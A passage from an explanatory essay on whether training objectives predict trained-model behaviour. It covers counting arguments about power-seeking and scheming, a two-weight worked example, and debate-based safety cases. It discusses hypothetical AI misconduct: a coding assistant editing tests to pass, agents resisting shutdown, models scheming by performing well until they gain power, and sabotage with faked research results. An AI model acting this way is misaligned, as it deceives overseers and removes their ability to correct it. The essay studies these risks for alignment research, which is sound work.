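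They suggest getting round this by multiplying the probabilities of individual mistakes to estimate the probability of a long list of them, since mistakes on different images were nearly independent in their experiments. This estimate could be badly wrong for a coding assistant. Suppose that, for each of ten problems, 1% of training runs produce an assistant that edits the tests. Multiplying gives a probability of 10^−20 that an assistant edits the tests on all ten, but if a single habit causes all the edits, the true probability is 1%.

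Errors that look small on a logarithmic scale also matter here. Being wrong by a factor of ten would count as good agreement in these experiments, but if the posterior puts the chance of an unsafe model at 0.5%, an error of that size could mean the true chance is 5%.

### Training in stages

The posterior also doesn't depend on the order of training. If developers train on one data set and then another, the formula multiplies the prior by exp(−n₁L₁) and exp(−n₂L₂), and the product is the same in either order. Gradient descent, however, usually ends up closer to fitting the data it used last. For example, a single weight might start at 0 and be trained with loss ½w² in one stage and ½(w − 1)² in the other, with the same number of examples in each. With a flat prior, the posterior is centred on 0.5. Gradient flow that runs for t = 5 in each stage ends at about 0.99 if ½(w − 1)² comes last and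 at about 0.01 if it comes first.

Language models are trained in several stages of very unequal size. Five million tokens of fine-tuning would be about a millionth of Olmo 3's pretraining text. Where the two conflict, a posterior over all the data together would mostly follow the pretraining text, yet fine-tuning visibly changes how models behave. Pretraining still matters, since a new pretraining run had a far larger effect than new safety training on which jailbreaks worked. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues infer that current safety fine-tuning makes only shallow changes from how easily it can be undone.

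The output distribution itself has no trouble with stages. The probability of a final model M is

P(M) = the sum over all pretrained models M₀ of P(M₀) × P(M, given a start from M₀),

but a developer who has already pretrained a model needs only the second factor, for that one M₀.

The stand-in is even harder to apply to training on rewards, because its formula assumes a fixed data set and a model trained on rewards produces its own data. The optimum of a KL-penalized reward has the form of a posterior, with the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) in place of exp(−nL), but it gives the probabilities of one model's responses rather than of different models, as the posterior here does. No one has a formula for how often training on rewards produces an assistant that edits tests.

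## Can counting the goals that fit training predict what a model will do?

Some researchers predict a trained agent's behaviour by counting possible goals, because they have no formula for what training on rewards produces. They consider all the goals the agent might have, work out what share of them would lead to some behaviour, and expect that behaviour if the share is high. The resulting probability comes from the count, not from observing training.

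### Most reward functions favour keeping options open

The best-known argument of this kind counts reward functions. In 2021, a year before objecting to reasoning from the optimum, Alex Turner and colleagues proved that most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains the result with an agent that can enter a left room, enter a right room or shut down permanently. It can never leave a room it has entered. The right room allows every pattern of movement the left room does, plus some others. Shutdown allows only one pattern, staying shut down.

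A reward function gives each state a number, and shuffling those numbers among the states produces other versions of the function. "Most" here means that, among all possible versions of any reward function, at least as many favour going right over going left as the reverse, and at least as many favour going left over shutting down as the reverse.

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, use a smaller example from the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the game can end in three ways: a nearby ghost kills Pac-Man, Pac-Man eats a cherry, or Pac-Man eats an apple. The three endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order:

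| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Death |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Death |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Four of the six versions favour staying alive, simply because there are two ways to end the game alive and one way to end it dead.

### Agents that can be redirected

Turner and Tadepalli's main result is that the agent doesn't have to be optimal. Let θ be the settings of some decision procedure, such as the three values in a row of the table, and let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is retargetable from A to B by n shuffles if, whenever θ makes A more likely than B, n different shuffles of θ each make B more likely than A. The shuffled settings must be permitted, and different shuffles must never lead to the same settings. Then, among all the shuffled versions of any θ, at least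 n times as many favour B as favour A. This is because each version that favours A leads to n versions that favour B, and no two of these are the same.

In the Pac-Man example n is 2, because we can swap the value of death with that of the cherry or the apple. Suppose an agent chooses each ending with a probability proportional to e^(points/5). It dies about 67% of the time when death is worth 10 points, 24% when death is worth 5 and 9% when death is worth nothing. This agent is far from optimal, but four of the six versions still make survival more likely than death. An agent that always chose the worst ending would give the same count. An agent that always ran into the ghost would give a different count, because shuffling the values would not change its behavior.

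The procedure can also be a whole training run, with the reward function as its settings. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game with a key in the first room and a sword in a later one. Suppose the reward depends on which items the agent holds at the end. If training produces an agent that stays in the first room because the key is worth more, swapping the two values should produce one that leaves to get the sword. This works only if the algorithm explores far enough to find the sword. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning method, never gets out of the first room under any of these rewards, so changing the reward can't redirect it. Turner and Tadepalli expect better algorithms to be easier to redirect, and they speculate that sufficiently advanced training will produce agents that seek power for most settings of the reward.

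This is a count of rewards that developers could have chosen, and developers don't choose at random. As Thorstad points out, an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them. If shutdown is worth 3 to an agent and no other state is worth more than 2, the agent may well shut down, as it does in Thorstad's example, no matter how many of the shuffled versions would not. A company that has already picked its reward needs to know which goals that one reward could produce.

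### Goals that fit the training data

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, hold the training reward fixed and count the goals an agent could have learned from it. They assume the agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function of its own. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent acted optimally in each state it visited during training.

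One example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" both fit the training. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on. The agent can't reach any training state from there, so the training data don't constrain the rewards that affect its choice. It receives the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return repeatedly to another state and receive that state's reward V times, where V is the expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less. If V is above 1 and shutting down is best under some goal, swapping the rewards of these two states makes carrying on better. The swap affects only states that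 the agent never saw in training, so the new goal also fits the training data.

With n such states, there are n swaps, and Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies. At least n/(n + 1) of the goals that favour one choice over the other favour avoiding shutdown, which is 90% for n = 9. The number n depends on the discount factor γ, the weight on a reward one step later. If the agent first reaches a state after k steps and can then stay there,

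V = γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ).

This is above 1 for states up to 22 steps away when γ = 0.9 and up to 459 steps away when γ = 0.99, so a more patient agent has more reasons to continue.

The result also requires that no reward be negative. If every state, including shutdown, gave a reward of −1, an agent that shut down would lose 1 point once, while an agent that carried on would lose 1 point at every step.

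### What the uniform draw leaves out

Krakovna and Kramar turn a share of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. They call this a simplifying assumption, and it ignores how learning works. In the red-door mazes, for example, many pairs of weights fit the training data, but gradient descent starting from zero always reaches the same one. Some learning algorithms may be unable to learn certain goals.

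CoinRun is evidence against the assumption. If the agent's rewards for unseen states were drawn at random, every unseen position would be equally likely to have the highest reward, and the agent would usually head for an arbitrary spot. Instead, it generalized in an orderly but unintended way, running to the end of the level as it had in training.

The share also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of connected states where the agent counts sheep and from which it can never return. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there over entering either room. Developers could then make most agents harmless by adding a Dreamland. One could reply that a sensible agent would value Dreamland's states similarly because they are much alike, but this gives up counting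 states, which was the basis for expecting agents to avoid shutdown. Pac-Man has the same problem. If there are four ghosts and death by each counts as a separate ending, some form of death has the highest value in two thirds of the versions.

Even without assuming that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the goals compatible with training, Krakovna and Kramar's construction shows that some of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Under their assumptions, an agent can therefore behave well in training and still resist shutdown later.

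### Predicting power-seeking without knowing the goal

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) asks how much one can predict from weaker assumptions. Tarsney's agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function drawn at random from a distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no pattern of values, and almost never give every outcome the same value, but it doesn't have to be uniform. An agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

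If one option lets an agent bring about everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the wider option extends the range of outcomes in every direction, the agent almost certainly chooses it, and would accept a small risk to get it. Survival and free information roughly fit this description. Most real choices don't, because gaining access to some outcomes usually means losing access to others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict every choice.

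The proof compares two kinds of power. For example, with ten possible outcomes, one option might let the agent eliminate any single outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other might let it raise the probability of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine at about 8% each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the rest equally prefers the first option, which gives it a good outcome every time instead of 92% of the time. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it that outcome 25% of the time instead of 11%. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose depends on which of these preferences is more common, and the assumption that all outcomes are treated alike doesn't determine that.

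The prediction is stronger when an agent has a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, where it could bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. That position is close to the best possible one for any goal, so most agents would want it unless getting it meant giving up a lot or they were already doing very well. The argument supports much weaker predictions in a world with many powerful competitors. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or close to random.

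Thorstad also points out that counting the goals that power would serve is not enough to predict that an AI system will disempower humanity. One has to show that the system cares too little about the consequences to be deterred by them. Money helps with most of a person's goals, but most people would not rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other people and the law.

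### The dispute over scheming

People have used a similar count to argue for scheming, which is a narrower prediction than power-seeking. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, uses the term for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Suppose developers reward a model for collecting gold coins. A model that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to do well: gold coins, something that closely accompanies them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over the whole future. Any of these goals could give it a reason to perform well until it has more power, if that strategy works. On this argument, more of the goals that lead to good performance belong to schemers than to non-schemers, so, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

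Carlsmith doubts this strict version because it assumes that training is equally likely to select any individual model that performs well. If a city has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a visitor who prefers Mexican food may still eat Mexican. Even an enormous ratio might not matter. Suppose there were 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of gradient descent could halve the number of goals remaining. Then 100 steps of selection against schemers would cancel the ratio, and a large run might have more than a million steps. Carlsmith gives more weight to a looser argument, that many routes lead to scheming and so it deserves substantial probability unless there is some good reason why training would avoid it. After weighing several other considerations, he puts the overall chance of scheming at about 25% for capable, goal-directed models trained by standard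 methods.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never generalize. They take a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions that fit the examples has more than 430 million digits. A function picked uniformly at random from these would get about one unseen problem in 20,000 right. Yet the network generalized, and wider networks usually generalize better, even though they can represent more of the functions that fit the examples and fail on unseen problems. Training can also produce such functions, as it did in the deliberately spoiled networks.

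Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. Its results depend on how one lists the possibilities. If the list is "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of 50%. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%. Turner agrees with them, and his 2024 memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, inspired by a draft of their essay, mainly criticises counting arguments about deception. He now regards thousands of hours spent proving theorems about power-seeking as misdirected.

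Carlsmith replied to Belrose and Pope that a rough count can be reasonable when you know nothing else, even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. If Bob went to a restaurant in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants and a hundred Mexican ones, a sensible first guess is that it was Chinese. That guess shouldn't change much if you learn that Bob chose golf last week, even though the city has far more cinemas than golf courses. Evidence about Bob's taste in food would change it, and Carlsmith agrees that good evidence about what training favours would quickly outweigh any count.

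The addition example is strong evidence against counting functions but weaker evidence against scheming. A network that has only memorized its examples fails on new problems of the same kind. A competent schemer would solve them, so the success of ordinary training on new problems doesn't show that training avoids producing schemers.

### Functions, weights and programs

Evan Hubinger replied to Belrose and Pope that they should have counted weight settings or programs instead of functions. Suppose a set of points lies on a straight line. Only one straight line passes through them, but a huge number of functions memorize the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. Many programs compute the line, however, because a short program leaves room for any amount of unused code, while a program that memorizes the points needs that room for its arbitrary answers. Counting programs therefore favors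 the line, which agrees with the measured bias of random networks towards simple functions.

Hubinger thinks the same kind of count can favour schemers. Suppose an aligned objective takes 20 bits to write down, and a scheming one takes 27 bits, 12 to make the objective long-term and 15 to specify its content. Random bits are 128 times as likely to produce the aligned objective as any particular scheming one. But the last 15 bits can be anything, so the probability of getting some scheming objective is 2^−12, 256 times the probability of getting the aligned one.

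The conclusion depends on these invented numbers. It requires that making an objective long-term takes fewer bits than specifying the aligned one, and it assumes that only one objective earns high reward without scheming. Another participant pointed out that there may be many, such as wanting things that closely accompany reward. If there were 256 of them, each taking 20 bits, the odds would be even. Belrose objected that random bits strongly favour short programs, which is a substantive assumption rather than indifference, and that a theory of programs may not apply to neural networks. Hubinger would be happy to count the weights of actual networks, but concedes that nobody understands them well enough to do so.

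A toy version of the coding assistant shows how much the prediction depends on the choice. Suppose the company locks the tests throughout training, but its customers leave them unlocked in three kinds of project. In each kind, the assistant either edits the tests or leaves them alone, so there are eight possible functions. All eight fit the training data, but only one never edits the tests.

Suppose also that the assistant is a network with five weights, each equally likely to be on or off. Two are general switches, and each of the other three belongs to one kind of project. The assistant edits the tests in a project only if both switches and that project's weight are on. The assistant could instead be written as a program made of random bits. If the first bit is 0, the program follows a built-in rule; otherwise, the next three bits determine what the assistant does in the three kinds of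 project.

| Method of counting | Calculation | Share that never edits |
|---|---|---|
| Functions, all equally likely | 1/8 | 12.5% |
| Weight settings, all equally likely | 25/32 | 78.1% |
| Random programs, built-in rule "never edit" | 1/2 + 1/16 | 56.3% |
| Random programs, built-in rule "always edit" | 1/16 | 6.3% |

The eight candidates and the training data are the same in every row. The two programming languages differ only in which rule has a short name, and that changes the share by a factor of nine.

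### What a counting argument needs

Any method of counting, weighted or not, gives each group of candidates a size, or measure, μ. For any behaviour B, the odds that training produces a model with B are

P(B) / P(not B) = μ(B) / μ(not B) × s,

where s compares how much probability training gives, per unit of μ, to candidates with B and to those without it. This is true by definition. A counting argument calculates the ratio of the two measures and assumes that s is close to 1. In the addition example, with functions as the measure and failing to generalize as B, s is almost unimaginably small. In Carlsmith's example with 100 halvings it is 2^−100. If Krakovna and Kramar's count gives odds of nine to one for avoiding shutdown, an s of one ninth is enough to make the odds even.

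The argument therefore needs a measure justified by facts about training, and evidence that training roughly follows it. The distribution of initial weights is a natural candidate, because training starts from weights drawn from it. Belrose would accept this measure but wouldn't call the result a counting argument. The Oxford group found that training and the posterior agreed to within a factor of ten. Even if that agreement carried over to goals, posterior odds of nine to one could mean any probability from 47% to 99% under training.

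Neither requirement has been met for scheming. Nobody can identify which weight settings of a large network make it a schemer, so nobody can measure what share of the possible settings do so. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the likelihood of deceptive alignment as ranging from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on inductive biases and on where the model is deployed.

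Hubinger points to experiments in which his team trained models to behave deceptively and then gave them ordinary safety training. The deceptive reasoning disappeared from small models but persisted in large ones. This is evidence against the idea that training automatically removes such reasoning. But as a critic replied, the researchers introduced the deception themselves, so the experiments don't measure how often training would produce it without that intervention.

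## How do the definitions differ on an example small enough to calculate?

For a large network, nobody can calculate the near-optimal set, the reachable set or the probability that training ends at a given model. Each takes only a few lines of algebra for a model with two weights, and there the three definitions give different answers.

The model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It only ever meets two inputs. The input (1, 1) comes 99.9% of the time, and (1, −1) comes with probability p = 0.001. The right answer to both is 1, and the loss is half the squared error. On the common input the model outputs s = w₁ + w₂, and on the rare one it outputs d = w₁ − w₂, so the average loss is

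L = ½(1 − p)(s − 1)² + ½p(d − 1)².

The desired behaviour is a roughly correct answer on the rare input, so a model succeeds if d is at least 0.5 and fails otherwise. A model with both weights at ½ answers the common input perfectly and outputs 0 on the rare one, and its loss is only 0.0005.

### One loss, several answers

The loss is zero only when s and d both equal 1, which means w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. The exactly optimal set contains only this model, so it forces success.

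With a tolerance of ε = 0.001 and s = 1, a model is near-optimal if ½p(d − 1)² is at most 0.001. This means (d − 1)² can be at most 2, so d can be anywhere from about −0.41 to 2.41. Near-optimal models can therefore succeed or fail on the rare input, although they all have s within 0.045 of 1. The failures that add the least to the loss have d just below 0.5, which adds about ½ × 0.001 × 0.5² = 0.000125. This is the violation gap, so with a tolerance of 0.0001, every near-optimal model would succeed on the rare input.

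Suppose the developers add a ridge penalty, (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂²), which is the same as (λ/4)(s² + d²). The penalized loss has a single optimum, with

d = 2p / (2p + λ).

At λ = 0.01 this is 0.002/0.012, or about 0.17, so a model that minimizes the penalized objective fails. It succeeds only if λ is at most 0.002. The penalty hardly affects the common input, where s is still 0.995.

Without a penalty, gradient flow gives

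d(t) = 1 − (1 − d(0))e^(−2pt),

and the formula for s has 1 − p in place of p. By t = 10 the error on the common input has shrunk to about two billionths of its starting value, while the error on the rare input has shrunk by 2%. If runs may start with s and d anywhere within 0.1 of zero and must stop at t = 10, d ends between about −0.08 and 0.12. This reachable set forces failure. A run from exactly zero succeeds only after t = (ln 2)/(2p), or about 347. Across all the permitted starts, every run that stops before t = 293 fails and every run that stops after t = 395 succeeds. In between, the outcome depends on the start.

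Early stopping and ridge can give opposite results here even when matched by setting λ = 1/t, as Ali and colleagues do. With training started from zero, d is 0.0198 for early stopping and 0.0196 for ridge at t = 10. At t = 400, early stopping reaches d = 0.55 and succeeds, while ridge with λ = 0.0025 gives d = 0.44 and fails.

Under the weighted definition, if the prior for d is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and each model is weighted by exp(−nL), the posterior for d is also normal, with mean np/(1 + np) and variance 1/(1 + np). At n = 1,000 the mean is exactly 0.5, so the probability of success is 0.5. The probability rises to about 0.91 at n = 10,000 and reaches 0.99 at about 24,500 examples.

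That calculation uses the average loss over the whole distribution. A real sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of containing no rare input. In that case, the posterior for d is the same as the prior, and the probability of success is 31%. Averaged over possible samples of this size, the probability of success is about 47%.

In this example one can also calculate the output distribution of training directly. If d starts with the same bell curve and gradient flow runs until time t, then

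P(success) = Φ(½e^(2pt) − 1),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is 31% at t = 10, 50% at t = 347 and 99.6% at t = 1,000. The posterior depends on n and this distribution depends on t, so they agree only for suitable pairs of values.

The two definitions agree exactly in one special case. *A Bayesian Perspective on Training Speed and Model Selection* (2020) cites a proof that, in noiseless linear regression with more weights than examples, drawing the initial weights from the prior and running gradient descent to convergence gives exact samples from the posterior. A data set with only common inputs is such a case. Training on it never changes d, so the probability of success is 31% under both definitions.

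| Models considered | Values of d | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly optimal | 1 | Success forced |
| Near-optimal, ε = 0.001 | −0.41 to 2.41 | Neither forced |
| Near-optimal, ε = 0.0001 | 0.55 to 1.45 | Success forced |
| Optimal with ridge penalty, λ = 0.01 | 0.17 | Failure forced |
| Reachable, start within 0.1 of zero, t = 10 | −0.08 to 0.12 | Failure forced |
| Reachable, same starts, t = 400 | 0.51 to 0.60 | Success forced |
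| Posterior, n = 1,000 | Mean 0.50, standard deviation 0.71 | Success has probability 0.50 |
| Posterior, n = 10,000 | Mean 0.91, standard deviation 0.30 | Success has probability 0.91 |

The definitions disagree because the second input is rare. If it came 5% of the time and everything else stayed the same, the near-optimal set at ε = 0.001 would run from d = 0.8 to 1.2, and the ridge optimum would be 0.91. Every permitted run would have d of at least 0.59 by t = 10, and the posterior probability of success at n = 1,000 would be 99.97%.

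### How the definitions are related

Any behaviour shared by the whole near-optimal set also appears at the optimum, but the first two rows of the table show that the converse is false.

The near-optimal and reachable sets have no such fixed relation. Runs that stop at t = 10 have an excess loss of at most 0.00058, so at ε = 0.001 the near-optimal set contains all of them. At ε = 0.0005 the near-optimal set covers values of d from 0 to 2, and the two sets overlap only partly. A model with s ≈ 1 and d = −0.05 is reachable but not near-optimal, and the model with s = d = 1 is near-optimal but not reachable. At ε = 0.0001 the two sets have no model in common, and they force opposite behaviours.

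Researchers who collect near-optimal neural networks encounter both kinds of mismatch. *Dropout-Based Rashomon Set Exploration for Efficient Predictive Multiplicity Estimation* (2024) describes how they reject retrained networks whose loss is too high and can also deliberately alter weights, which may find near-optimal networks that retraining would miss.

Training also may not reach the exactly optimal model. Under gradient flow, the error on the rare input keeps shrinking but never reaches zero in finite time, unless it starts there.

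A behaviour that the reachable set forces has probability 1, but a behaviour can be very likely without being forced. When d's starting value is drawn from a bell curve, every value of d is reachable, so the reachable set forces nothing even at t = 1,000, when 99.6% of runs succeed.

If the near-optimal set forces a behaviour, the probability of that behaviour is at least the probability that a run ends within ε of the best loss. In the example, ε has to be below the violation gap of 0.000125. A run from zero starts with a loss of 0.5 and reaches 0.00048 at t = 10. This is a 99.9% reduction, but the remaining loss is still almost four times the violation gap.

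### What carries over to large networks

The effect of frequency carries over best to language models. In the example, the violation gap is proportional to p and the time to success is proportional to 1/p. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks at controlled frequencies into the pretraining text of language models with 4 million to 4 billion weights. The models learned the more frequent tasks first, and only the larger models learned the rare ones.

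The optimizer affects how much rarity slows training. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, analysed a loss much like this one, a sum of squares weighted by frequency. Gradient descent is slow on the rare terms because their gradients are small. Sign descent, a simplified relative of Adam, uses only the sign of each gradient, so it progresses equally fast on all terms. When they trained a small version of GPT-2, stochastic gradient descent made little or no progress on rare words, while Adam made progress on both common and rare words.

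Sign descent changes the result for the two-weight model too. Suppose each weight moves at speed 1 in infinitely small steps. From zero, both weights rise together until s is almost 1, at about t = 0.5. Then w₁ keeps rising while w₂ falls, so s barely changes and d passes 0.5 at about t = 0.75. A run that stops at t = 10 therefore succeeds. This requires very small steps, because with steps of 0.01, s usually jumps past 1, both weights turn back together, and d stays where it started.

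Sign descent is not always better with rare data, though. Under Zipf's law, the k-th most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) finds that, as the vocabulary grows, sign descent scales better than gradient descent only if word frequencies fall off at this rate or more slowly, and scales worse if they fall off faster.

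Other features arise because the example is so simple. The inputs (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, so gradient descent on one never changes the answer to the other. If the model had a single weight and output wx₁, it would give the same answer to both inputs, so learning the common one would be enough, and the violation gap would be 0.125, a thousand times as large. If it output w(x₁ + x₂), it would always answer 0 on the rare input, and even the exact optimum would fail.

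In real networks, training on common data can also undo what a model has learned about rare data. Huang and colleagues kept a task's overall frequency fixed but inserted its examples in larger batches at longer intervals, and the models learned the task less well. Updates from ordinary text interfered with what their small models had learned from the rare task. A small network may therefore never learn a rare behaviour, whereas the model in the example only takes longer to learn it.

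Real pretraining runs also differ from the example in when the error falls. In the example, the error on the rare input falls fastest at the start, so the 2% improvement by t = 10 is enough to predict success at t = 347. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tracked the loss on individual tokens in more than 100 pretraining runs in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*. A typical token's loss stayed on a plateau, dropped over a short stretch of training, and then levelled off. So a developer who saw no progress on a rare case halfway through a run could not conclude that the model would still fail at the end.

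Because the example is linear, it also has a single optimum, and the near-optimal set is one ellipse around it. In general, the set can include models from several separate minima, as Semenova and colleagues point out. Training results also don't always form a single bell curve. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that when networks learned addition from different seeds, their performance on longer problems fell into two clusters at many model sizes, one high and one low, with few networks near the average.

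Some networks do train almost like linear models. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that under gradient descent a network behaves like a linear function of its weights in the limit of infinite width, and finds close agreement at practical widths. But in this limit the network's internal representations hardly change. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) considers that unrealistic, because ordinary networks learn new features as they train.

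Fine-tuning may be closer to the example. Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) showed in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* that penalizing the squared distance between the weights and their pretrained values brings the model closer to its linear approximation. Their bound on the difference between the two grows with training time, and too strong a penalty can make the fine-tuned model worse at its task. They note that fine-tuning without such a penalty isn't always close to linear. The formulas for d are therefore a better guide to a short, penalized fine-tuning run than to pretraining.

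## Which safety claims can each definition support?

In the two-weight example, the same loss forced success under some definitions and failure under others, so a safety claim based on an objective has to use a definition that suits the claim. The company might claim that its coding assistant never misuses the administrator's password, that it does so in at most a certain fraction of sessions, or that the training run probably didn't produce an assistant that misuses it. A critic might claim that more training on the same reward pushes the assistant towards misuse.

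| Claim | Definition that can support it | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model never does X | Near-optimal set or reachable set | A proof covering every model in the set, and evidence that the released model belongs to it |
| The model does X in at most a given fraction of cases | Near-optimal set | A limit on the model's excess loss, a minimum cost for each X, and the same mix of cases in use |
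| This run probably did not yield a model that does X | Output distribution of training | Many comparable runs, or a theory that has passed tests against such runs |
| More training on this objective pushes towards X | Reachable set, followed over time | The rate of X at successive points in a run, or an analysis of the updates |

Facts about exactly optimal models support none of the first three claims on their own, because the company can't show that its assistant is exactly optimal. The near-optimal set supports "never" only if the assistant's excess loss is below the violation gap, which is tiny for rare situations. The theorems about low-regret agents cover whole near-optimal sets, but they establish what an agent must know, not what it refrains from doing. The best support for "never" often comes from outside the model. For example, if a session gives the assistant no access to the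 password, the assistant can't misuse it, however it was trained.

A claim about a fraction of cases is easier to support. The company can also test the finished assistant directly, without relying on the training objective. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models sabotage safety research when they work as coding assistants in an AI lab, and found no confirmed instances. Such results can put an upper bound on the rate of sabotage in similar situations but, as with training runs that all agree, even 3,000 sessions without sabotage would not rule out sabotage in one session in a thousand.

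A claim about the run needs evidence from other runs. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) studies preference training on three models with 7 billion weights each. It reports variances that differ by two to three orders of magnitude and warns that a single run gives no guarantee about the distribution.

The fourth claim is about the direction in which training moves a model. An optimum shows at most where training would end if it went on long enough and didn't get stuck. Training can move away from the optimum at first, as it did for the assistant that began with 40% honest work. Geoffrey Irving, who helped devise one of the main proposals for supervising very capable AI, gave an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. A Go program that trains for long enough against an opponent of fixed strength learns to exploit that opponent's weaknesses, so its reward goes up while it gets worse at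 Go and loses badly to a strong player. Detecting this requires testing the program against other opponents during training.

### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sketches a possible safety case for an AI whose work people can't easily check. The AI does research for an AI company inside a datacentre with no outside connection. It might work for 12 hours on a task that would take people one or two weeks, then return something like a research paper, after which staff reset the datacentre. The main danger the paper considers is sabotage, such as the AI returning faked results.

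The company trains this AI through debate, which Irving helped devise. One model defends an answer, another attacks it, and a judge's decision determines their rewards. The debaters keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The attacker says one function returns a wrong value, the defender traces through the function, and they end up disagreeing over which version of a library is installed. The judge can check that without understanding the rest of the program.

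The safety case makes four key claims, which rely on different things:

- Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game, in which neither debater could gain much by changing its policy. This is a claim about reachability, since the training procedure has to end up there.
- In every approximate equilibrium, the AI gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases. This is a claim about near-optimality.
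- The error rate stays low during use. This relies on reachability again, because training continues, and on how the company deploys the AI.
- The company can tolerate that many errors. This depends on the conditions of deployment.

Together, the first two claims apply an asymptotic guarantee. UK AISI's alignment team defines this in its research agenda as a proof that a system will meet some specification if the process that produces it gets enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. Developers would combine the proof with evidence that the real process converges. Pfau's *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* describes this approach as a middle ground between testing alone and a full proof that a model obeys its specification on every input.

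If a proof covers only the limit of endless training, the violation gap could be zero, and then no real training run would qualify for the guarantee. Developers can use a guarantee only if it includes a threshold for how close to equilibrium a model must be.

### How close is close enough?

The main obstacle to the second key claim is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater makes a false argument whose flaw nobody can find. Suppose a number is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. One of these statements is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which one to attack.

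Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the rules so that a prover breaks the question into sub-claims and an estimator gives each one a probability. Apart from a small starting reward, the prover can gain only by correctly saying that a probability is too high or too low. With ten ranges, the estimator can give each range a 10% chance of containing the factor. If the prover can't locate the factor either, it can't find a probability that is far off.

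This work was still forthcoming when Buhl and colleagues wrote their sketch. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability, and the July 2026 revision corrects it. An argument has stability number m if, whenever each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most c, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most mc. Suppose a conclusion depends on what most studies found, and two thirds of them support it. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so m = 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 steps to be right, m = 100.

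Let d be the number of times the debaters break a claim down. The theorem concerns equilibria in which the prover commits to a policy and the estimator responds to it. If both are within α of their best payoffs, and

α < e / m^(d+1),

then the prover answers more than a share 1 − 5e of questions correctly. For m = 4, d = 5 and e = 0.01, at least 95% of the answers are right if α is below 0.0000024, on a scale where payoffs lie between −1 and 1. The theorem also requires almost every question to have a stable breakdown, with exceptions no more common than 2.4 in a million, and it has a similar condition on whether the prover can answer all the sub-questions.

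This result applies to near-optimal policies, but the tolerance is extremely small. Even if payoffs varied by only 0.1 from debate to debate, a developer would need more than a billion debates to measure the average payoff that precisely. The developer would also have to know the best possible payoff.

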